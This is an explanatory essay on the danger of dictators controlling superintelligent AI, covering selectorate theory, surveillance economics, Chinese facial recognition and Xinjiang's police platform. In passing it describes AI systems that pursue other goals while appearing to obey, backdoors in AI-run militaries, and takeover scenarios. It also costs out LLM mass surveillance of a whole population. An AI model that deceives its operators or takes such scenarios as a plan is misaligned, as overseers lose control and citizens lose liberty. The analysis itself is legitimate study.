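# Superintelligent AI in the hands of dictators, and what U.S.-China rivalry does to the risk

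## What it means for a dictator to control superintelligent AI

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from physics to military planning. No such system exists yet, though companies in both the United States and China say they aim to build one. One fear is that a dictator might gain control of such AI and use it to rule without any check, so some people argue that no dictator should control superintelligence.

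Few people would openly argue the opposite, but the claim is broader than it sounds. The word "any" covers existing autocrats, presidents who won a fair election and then made themselves irremovable, and conceivably the heads of AI companies. The claim also rests on both a moral judgement and predictions about technology, and the predictions are open to doubt. People also disagree about whether competition between the United States and China makes it more or less likely that a dictator will control superintelligent AI.

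### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It reserves "superintelligence" for something far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records two thresholds that experts use: AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, and AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The lower threshold is enough for the political danger, because a ruler would already have a system that does the work of officials, engineers and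 officers better than they do.

Nobody knows when such AI might arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved earlier, many to within a decade.

Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has also been the U.S. government's official term for artificial intelligence. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations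 or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition would include a spam filter. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), but Giella, writing a week after that period ended, still gives the old statutory wording.

Usage is now inconsistent. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Readers could easily misread texts like the federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which announces that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The initiatives on that site include faster permits for data centres and a competition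 for schoolchildren. Its slogan is therefore weak evidence that the government has decided to race towards AI that outstrips all human beings, whatever individual officials may want. The claim about dictators concerns superintelligence in that older sense, which the technology industry mostly writes as one word.

### Who controls an AI system, and who counts as a dictator

Controlling an AI system means having the power to decide what developers train it to do, whom it obeys and who may use it. At present, a single company usually has all of this power over its own models. Masnick, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, describes how, in June 2026, the American company Anthropic offered its new Mythos 5 model only to organisations it had vetted and gave everyone else Fable 5, a related model with extra safeguards. Customers who pay to use Fable 5 don't control it, because Anthropic still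 makes these decisions.

A dictator is a ruler whom no election, court, legislature or other body can in practice remove or overrule. A constitution may provide for removing a leader whom nobody would dare to remove. An authoritarian government is one, run by a person or a party, that citizens cannot replace through free elections. Accountable governance means that those who control AI must answer to others who can stop, correct or replace them. It does not require everybody to own a superintelligence. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes spreading AI among the population from putting a democratic government in charge of it. Either arrangement could be accountable or unaccountable.

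These definitions are easy to apply to a general who has shot his rivals. They need more care elsewhere.

Suppose nine people at the head of a ruling party jointly control their country's AI, and a majority of them can depose the leader. The government is authoritarian because citizens cannot vote it out, but the leader is not a dictator because his eight colleagues can overrule him. Ordinary citizens may not feel the difference, but it matters for AI because a system that obeyed only the leader might let him rule without the colleagues who now check his power. The obvious real case is China, which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs. Its government can safely be called authoritarian, but whether it is a dictatorship is disputed because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the party's leading bodies could still remove Xi Jinping.

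An elected president who ignores a court ruling has broken the law, but voters or legislators may still be able to remove that president. The president becomes a dictator when those ways of removing them fail too, for instance because the next election never takes place or because nobody will enforce an impeachment. American courts did restrain the executive in a dispute over AI in 2026. Anthropic had refused demands from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about what its model Claude should be able to do. The Trump administration responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, ordering federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and forbidding defense contractors to do any business with it. Gellis and Masnick, also of Techdirt, report that in August a federal court in California found these measures to be unlawful retaliation for protected speech and permanently blocked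 them. If the administration had continued the measures despite the ruling, it would have been ignoring the courts in the sense meant here.

A company founder with a majority of the votes is a harder case. Shareholders cannot dismiss the founder, who therefore has full control of the company's AI. But the founder does not rule anyone, and courts, police and legislators can still intervene. Sufficiently capable AI could let the founder escape those limits too. Two founders of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised this concern with a third, Elon Musk, in September 2017, while the group was negotiating over a new for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", but that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if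 he chose.

Musk's written proposal was milder. He expected to have initial control "unequivocally", but wrote that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He broke off the talks on the day the email arrived. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk, by then the head of a competing AI company, was suing it, so the selection serves OpenAI's side of the dispute. The emails are still good evidence that people building AI took the risk of a founder becoming a dictator seriously nine years ago. Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind might create such a dictatorship.

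A dictator can host AI without controlling it. Suppose an absolute monarch's country hosts data centres owned by a foreign company, which decides abroad what its models do and who may use them. The monarch has some leverage, because he or she can cut the power or send soldiers into the building. Whether the soldiers could gain control of the AI would depend on whether they found a working copy of the model and staff able to run it, or machines that the owner could disable remotely. A contract might give the monarch more control than a seizure would, if it provided a system trained to the monarch's specifications.

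### How the danger differs from loss of control and from crime

A superintelligent AI controlled by a dictator does exactly what the dictator wants. This problem is the reverse of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines", two of which differ on whether superintelligence can be controlled. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a lead large enough to overpower every rival, and they assume that its operators will be able to control it. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect much the same speed and power but think that nobody will learn to control such systems in time. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power between states. Some of them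 still worry about extreme concentrations of power, so a person can fear an AI-backed ruler without expecting sudden world domination, though that fear still assumes that the AI will obey.

Safety research that makes AI reliably follow its operator's instructions lowers the risk of losing control of it, but doesn't protect anyone from an operator who is a tyrant, and may even make a tyrant's plans more practical. Dickens, who favors a pause in frontier AI development, counts permanent dictatorship among the "post-alignment" risks, which remain after researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He points out that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could give its controllers such an advantage, and everyone else would then keep their civil liberties only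 as long as those controllers allowed it.

The two dangers can still result from the same decision. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present world of separate powers into a hierarchy with itself at the top, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place itself. A would-be dictator who overestimated the system's obedience could try to put their state at the top and end up putting the superintelligence there instead.

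Criminal misuse of AI also differs from a dictator's control of it, because criminals don't govern anyone and the state can still pursue them. A gang that uses AI to empty bank accounts, or a terrorist who uses it to design a pathogen, may do enormous harm. But companies can vet their customers, and governments can order companies to shut off a dangerous service. Neither step helps when the danger is the ruler who gives the government its orders.

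### Who controls frontier AI in December 2026

Companies control frontier AI, the most capable AI that exists at a given time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, of which DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot are among the best known.

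The Chinese companies are some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, but the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in the story. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips and other technology abroad. A small gap in test scores is compatible with a delay that long, because the scores measure how well a model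 performs, not how long ago a rival reached the same level.

Neither government decides from day to day what these models do. Both could interfere.

The American government has several legal routes to control over an AI company. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes such powers, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act, made to mobilise industry for war, has become a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy. The government could also seize a company outright. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the Constitution lets the government take any private property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation. In the simplest version, the government takes control by buying every share at the market price. Porcaro speculates that it might get Anthropic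 for much less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to go public.

Less drastic government powers have already restricted access to AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, alerted it to a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic shut off access to both models, as Masnick recounts. The administration's general policy is less coercive. An executive order from the same month refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, although the National Security Agency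 uses a secret test to decide which models count as frontier models, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains. A White House accord that company heads signed in September is also voluntary.

The Chinese government's powers are at least as wide, and companies have far less room to resist them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Rules in force since 2023 require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could sway opinion, and company law provides for party cells inside private firms. Chinese courts work under the party's leadership, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have no independent judge to turn to. Even so, the legal power to command dozens of competing companies does not by itself give one person control over what their models do. The two countries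 differ more in who could stop a leader from misusing frontier AI than in whether the state could take control of it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for keeping superintelligence away from every dictator comes down to four premises:

1. AI can free a ruler from needing other people.
2. Someone could obtain such control.
3. The result could last.
4. It would be very bad.

The first three are predictions, and doubt about each one lowers the chance that all three are true. If the first has an even chance of being true, the second has an even chance given the first, and the third has an even chance given both, then the chance of all three is one in eight. Those numbers are only an illustration, but even a one-in-eight chance of something very bad and very long-lasting would justify a good deal of effort to prevent it.

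The consequences differ depending on which premise is false. If AI cannot replace the soldiers and officials on whom rulers depend, a dictator with superintelligence would be better armed than earlier dictators but still vulnerable to a coup. If nobody could obtain that kind of control, because several rivals always had comparable systems, the danger would shrink to the ordinary one of bad governments with good technology. If the control could not last, the world would face a terrible but temporary reign. The last premise is a value judgment, so someone who believes in a benevolent dictator, or who thinks the alternatives are worse, can accept every prediction and still reject the claim about "any" dictator.

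## Why dictators need other people, and how AI could end that need

Every dictator has relied on soldiers, police, informers, officials and a working population, because one person cannot guard a border, collect taxes and run the courts. The need to keep enough of these people willing limits what a dictator can do, even where no law does. The first of the four premises is that AI could remove this limit by doing their work.

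### How a ruler pays for support

Selectorate theory, an influential account of the bargain between rulers and their supporters, starts from the assumption that leaders want to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) set out the main idea in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, and four American political scientists developed the theory in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

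The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the supporters a leader depends on. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader currently needs. If enough members defect to a rival, and the leader cannot quickly replace them, the rival takes power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

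A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, business privileges and protection from the law, or with public goods, such as schools and honest courts, which benefit everyone. A leader can afford to bribe a thousand generals and relatives but not forty million voters, so leaders with large coalitions have to compete by governing well. Autocrats depend on small coalitions, so for them "bad policy is often good politics", as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put it.

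The price of loyalty depends on the state's revenue (R), the number of people in the winning coalition (W) and the number in the selectorate (S). A challenger who took over could give each member of a new coalition at most R/W. But a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of getting into that coalition, so defecting is worth W/S × R/W = R/S on average. The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than R/S, or about W × R/S for the whole coalition, and can keep the rest.

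Suppose the revenue is $10 billion and the coalition has 1,000 members. A junta that draws its supporters from a pool of 2,000 officers must pay each supporter $5 million, or half the revenue in total. A party boss who can draw his from a million party members must pay each only $10,000, or $10 million in total. The boss can pay 1/500 as much because his supporters know how easily he could replace them. The calculation leaves out public goods. It also leaves out the risk that a failed defector will be shot, which makes loyalty cheaper still.

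AI would reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs (W) and increase the number of available substitutes. If a machine can do an officer's work, the ruler needs fewer officers and can more easily replace those who remain. In the limiting case, W falls to zero, and the ruler no longer has to pay supporters or worry that they will defect. No regime has come near that limit.

The theory probably makes dictators look safer than they are. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small ruling circle often have seniority, skills or followers of their own, so they don't necessarily lose their position when the ruler falls. If so, defecting is less risky than the formula implies. Milan Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 fit this objection. About two thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds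 of that group, or close to half of all the dictators in the period.

The public matters too, partly because rulers respond to the threat of a revolt and the threat of a coup in opposite ways. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when a popular revolt is the greater threat and concentrate power when a coup is. AI that made revolt hopeless would remove one of the few selfish reasons a dictator has to liberalise.

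### When soldiers and workers refuse

In March 1917 crowds in Petrograd, the Russian capital, were demanding bread and an end to the monarchy. On the 11th, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment obeyed an order to fire on them. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again, shot their commander and went to get neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of troops had mutinied. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated three days later.

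Unarmed workers can help bring down a ruler. Iran's oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, during months of mass protest against the Shah, and cut off most of the exports that funded his government. He had one of the best-equipped armies in the region, but it could not run the oil industry in the strikers' place. He left the country in January 1979 and never returned. The demonstrations and doubts within the army also contributed to his fall.

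Tom Davidson, a researcher who co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups, describes a more gradual case in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. Officers who had seized power in Ghana eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with their rule. Davidson says this happened because soldiers are "ultimately continuous with the rest of society" and cannot make a country function by force when more and more people refuse to cooperate.

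Refusal can spread quickly because soldiers watch one another. Davidson cites *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that troops in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. An army can therefore obey a dictator whom most of its members detest, then stop within days once they no longer expect each other to obey.

Fear of such a collapse restrains rulers long before it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, argues that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, who might then overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

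### What AI would have to replace

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator would no longer need a coalition to administer the country and prevent uprisings if AI that obeyed the dictator performed the key functions of the state. The dictator would only have to replace enough people that the state could keep running even if the rest refused to cooperate.

A superintelligence would by definition do the intellectual part of this work better than any human, but it would need robots or people to do the physical part. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a future "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It has no body, but it could operate existing robots and in theory design new ones. People would still have to build the new robots, at least at first.

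Soldiers matter most to a ruler's survival and are among the hardest people to replace. Armed forces in 2026 have drones that can find and attack targets with little human guidance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a company that competes with Chinese developers, reports that the Chinese military already uses models from DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These machines can kill people in the open, but they cannot yet search a block of flats, guard thousands of prisoners or occupy a city for a month, and they still need human crews to transport, arm and repair them. But a dictator who wants only to survive at home needs a much smaller robot force than one who wants to invade a neighbour. Some coups might have ended differently if the ruler had controlled a few armed robots around the palace.

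Police work consists of finding people and physically stopping them. Cameras with face recognition and software that searches phone records already do much of the finding, but human officers still make the arrests. A government can punish some offenders from a distance by freezing a bank account or blocking a train ticket, but it can't clear a square full of determined people that way.

An informer tells the police what they cannot observe themselves, such as what a colleague says about the government over drinks. Today's AI can read messages, transcribe telephone calls and pose as a sympathetic stranger in an online group, but it cannot hear a conversation in a kitchen if everyone has left their phones elsewhere. People who know that AI reads their messages will have more of their conversations in person, away from their phones, though organising a large movement that way is slow.

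Officials spend much of their day reading applications, checking them against rules, drafting replies and looking for irregularities in tax returns. AI systems in 2026 can do a large share of this work, but they still make mistakes that no competent clerk would make, and applicants can deceive them with forged documents or hidden instructions. They also can't do physical tasks such as inspecting a bridge. Officials sometimes quietly use their discretion to soften a bad law. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if operators succeed in controlling their AI systems, those systems would not build independent power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience.

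That makes them attractive to a dictator, but an elected government might also adopt them simply because they are faster and cheaper, which could leave the next leader with a civil service that never objects. Davidson argues that a leader trying to escape the usual checks needs an ideological justification plausible enough for human supporters to rally behind. He told AXRP that sufficiently capable AI would let the leader do without many of those supporters.

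A dictator who replaced taxpaying workers with AI would also no longer depend on the population for tax revenue. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education under autocratic rule helped bring about democracy two generations later. The paper compares a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or other natural wealth instead of taxes. A rentier government can pay the elite and the army without needing much from the population.

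In 2026 AI writes software and does much office work, but people still grow the food, lay the cables and look after the sick, and no government could finance itself from AI alone. Oil states are an imperfect comparison for a state that could, because their rulers still need human soldiers and officials. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money but also needed the men who pumped the oil. A ruler funded by automated industry would escape that dependence on workers only if machines also kept the industry running.

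### What it would cost to watch everyone

Surveillance is where machines have come closest to replacing people, at least on price. East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, relied on people. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and another 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the German authority that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi, officially or unofficially. At that ratio, a country of 1.4 billion people, about the population of China, would need 24.5 million staff and informers.

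The Stasi also had to find willing informers. DW reports that their main motive was political ideology, so the system depended on having enough believers.

Suppose a government has a language model read 20,000 tokens a day for each of those 1.4 billion people. A token is a short piece of text, and 20,000 of them make about 15,000 English words, or well over an hour and a half of speech. The total is 28 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 quadrillion a year. At $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.02 billion a year, or 73 cents per person.

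Google charged that price for its cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in July 2026, according to the price tracker *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite API Pricing Calculator*. The model host Doubleword charges $0.09 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, or $0.05 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for the answer, which would reduce the annual bill to about half a billion dollars. Google's stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 until the end of December and $1.50 from January 2027, which would raise the annual bill to $7.7 billion and then $15.3 billion. These figures cover only input. Writing a 100-token note on each person each day would add about $9 million a year at Doubleword's standard price.

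For comparison, a country of 1.4 billion with the Stasi's ratio of staff to citizens would have a secret police of eight million, counting only full-time staff. If each cost only $10,000 a year, the payroll would be $80 billion. The comparison applies only to reading and listening, because the Stasi's staff also broke into flats, interrogated suspects and guarded buildings, which a language model doesn't do. The government would also have to collect the text, which would require cooperative phone companies and a way around encryption.

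The hardware would not be a great obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token, and each of those parameters requires roughly two arithmetic operations. Reading 28 trillion tokens a day therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the job would need around 21,000 H100s, which would fill one large data centre.

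Knowing what to do with the results is harder. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the government, or 14,000 people in all, and the model is right 99% of the time about plotters and innocent people alike. It will correctly flag 13,860 plotters, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else. That is 14 million innocent people, about 1,000 for every real plotter. If its mistakes fell on people at random each day, it would flag 97% of innocent citizens at least once within a year.

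Even a dictator who doesn't care about justice would need a great many police officers to arrest 14 million people, and the arrests would make enemies of the suspects' families. A second test that was also 99% accurate, and whose mistakes were entirely unrelated to the first test's, would cut the number of innocent suspects to about ten per plotter. In practice the two tests would probably share many mistakes, because both would rely on the same messages. Careful plotters would also avoid writing anything suspicious, and a government has few real plots from which a model could learn to recognise new ones.

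The same test is much more useful to a ruler when the suspects are insiders. Suppose ten out of 1,000 senior officers are planning a coup. The test would flag nearly all ten and only about ten innocent colleagues, and a dictator can easily have twenty officers followed or dismissed. Insiders have overthrown far more dictators than crowds have, so even an imperfect machine reader could protect a ruler from the people most likely to remove him, long before it could police the whole population.

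The Stasi could not protect him from a general refusal to enforce his rule. Civil-rights activists occupied its office in Erfurt on 4 December 1989, and citizens stormed its headquarters in Berlin on 15 January 1990. It had more information about its opponents than almost any secret police in history, but its armed staff did not fight for the buildings.

### Engineers, chips and disobedient machines

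One objection is that AI would only change whom or what a dictator depends on. A ruler who replaced the secret police with AI would still need engineers to maintain the system, suppliers to provide its chips, and the AI itself to obey.

Selectorate theory suggests that the engineers would be dangerous to the ruler because there would be so few of them. If only 2,000 people in the country can keep the system running and the ruler needs 1,000 of them, they could demand half the revenue, as the junta's officers could. They could also do more damage than a mutinous regiment, since one update might turn ten thousand drones running the same software against the ruler, without anyone having to persuade soldiers to change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI-controlled armed forces could make coups more likely, because somebody might take over the controlling systems through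 political subversion, a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack.

But a thousand engineers are easier to watch, pay and intimidate than an army, as the example of the thousand officers suggests. Fewer engineers might also be needed over time. Anthropic reports that developers increasingly use AI to help build new models, and a system that could maintain itself would leave the engineers with as little leverage as everyone else. Until then, soldiers and officials who expected to be replaced would have a reason to act against the dictator while they still could, so the transition might be the most dangerous time for a dictator.

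Dependence on foreign chips is real at present, especially for China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on chip sales to China and would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but Chinese executives have complained of the same shortage. Cutting off the supply would mainly limit growth, because chips that a government already owns keep working for years. The mass reading of messages described above would need only about 21,000 old chips. A foreign supplier is also a weaker check than a conscript, because it may never learn what its chips are doing and has no relatives in the crowd.

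Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Veitch observes that such states govern largely through fear and through loyalty to the nation or the party, neither of which works on software. A government can't imprison an AI agent or threaten it into confessing, and "machine loyalty", in Veitch's view, is only a simulation of loyalty. Agents that could copy themselves and move elsewhere would be even harder to discipline.

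Part of this argument fails because a dictator needs obedience, and a system that reliably carries out orders is useful whether or not it feels any loyalty to the party. The argument is stronger when training has not made the system reliable. Fear keeps many disloyal generals in line, but if an AI system had learned to pursue some other goal while appearing to obey, the dictator would have few ways to deter it and might not notice the problem until the system controlled the army. Developers in 2026 cannot guarantee that their models will follow instructions in every situation, and a dictator's advisers may be afraid to report flaws in the leader's favourite project.

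So the first premise holds only if somebody learns to control AI well enough for a ruler to trust it with his life. Until then, a cautious dictator might keep some human guards, and would still depend on them. A reckless one might replace them before AI can be reliably controlled. Even if the machines disobeyed him, his subjects could not count on benefiting. The soldiers in Petrograd refused to fire on people much like themselves, and a disobedient AI would have no such reason to side with the people.

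## What AI already does for authoritarian governments

No government has a superintelligence, but police forces have used narrower kinds of AI for about a decade. The most careful measurements of the effects come from China and cover facial recognition software that predates modern chatbots. Local police bought this software mainly after protests.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and authoritarian rule strengthen each other. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from the world's news. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. A 2018 contract required one firm to supply a police department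 in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

When unrest rose in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings), the local police bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, went with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. That doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for its police. So the economists repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but gives police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

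It is harder to tell whether the tools worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble. Simply comparing places with and without it could therefore make AI look useless. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already had more AI. Each additional standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the cut was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that places with more police AI were simply better run.

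The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Prefectures did not get the AI at random, so some other difference between heavy buyers and the rest could explain the result. A cut of a quarter also leaves most of the weather's effect in place. In November 2022, after these data end, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demanded an end to COVID lockdowns. The cameras did not prevent the protests, though police later traced many of the participants, partly through their phones. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

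A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were also hiring fewer people and putting a larger share of recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a regime needs to keep order.

The suppliers benefited too. Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of them were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably in part because police contracts give firms access to surveillance video, which they can use to train better software for any customer. The economists describe a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation, which then makes repression more effective. They do not claim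 that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### Who buys these tools abroad

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

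The two countries differed more in their customers. American companies sold mainly to mature democracies, while roughly half of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, a category that includes many governments that are not dictatorships. China might simply trade more with such countries, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. After that adjustment, an autocracy or weak democracy was still 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China, while American exports showed no such pattern.

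In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, these governments were also seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. They did not buy more American AI in such years, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese AI when they had unrest.

It is unclear whether the purchases kept any government in power. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear by chance about 11% of the time. Governments that bought the technology during unrest also tended to import Chinese arms at such times, and the quality of their elections fell. Beraja and colleagues therefore treat the AI as one part of a broader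 crackdown and do not claim that it caused the decline. Election quality also fell where such governments bought American AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police went much further in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers data about residents and tells officers whom to investigate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reviews the public evidence on the platform, including human-rights investigations, procurement notices and leaked screenshots. The platform combines biometric and medical records with data on people's movements, messages and use of utilities, and draws on a database of second-hand cars. Officials can enter that a resident has donated to a mosque or preached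 without permission. Some cameras that feed the platform run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app officers used to communicate with the platform, and found that it flagged people for such things as using too much electricity. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin about one week in June 2017. According to the bulletin, the platform had listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officers sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

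Accounts differ on how much AI was involved in these decisions. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, refers to "AI-driven risk scoring". According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), police sometimes acted on uncertain probabilistic results. But Sania and colleagues cite investigators who found that simple rules determined detentions, not a trained model's predictions. All three accounts are second-hand, and the authorities have not released the results of their own trials.

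If the rules were that simple, the advanced technology collected the data and a crude checklist selected the people. The government could act even on a very inaccurate list because it had camps, guards and a dense network of local informants in Xinjiang. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) describes surveillance technology there as working alongside grid management, in which officials divide neighbourhoods into small cells and assign people to watch each one. Xinjiang is the strongest evidence that AI can make mass repression more thorough, but it offers little support for the claim that AI can carry out such repression without a large workforce.

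### Language models that leave things out

Language models can also be useful to a government because people increasingly ask them about history and politics. China's rules for generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values". CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, counts 611 services that had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between zero and 2.8% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, they were sometimes badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize,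 as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics, which wouldn't be expected if it came from Chinese developers using different training text or having less money to spend on quality. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four, was also the only one released before the regulations took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu still caution that this kind of comparison can't prove the regulations caused the refusals.

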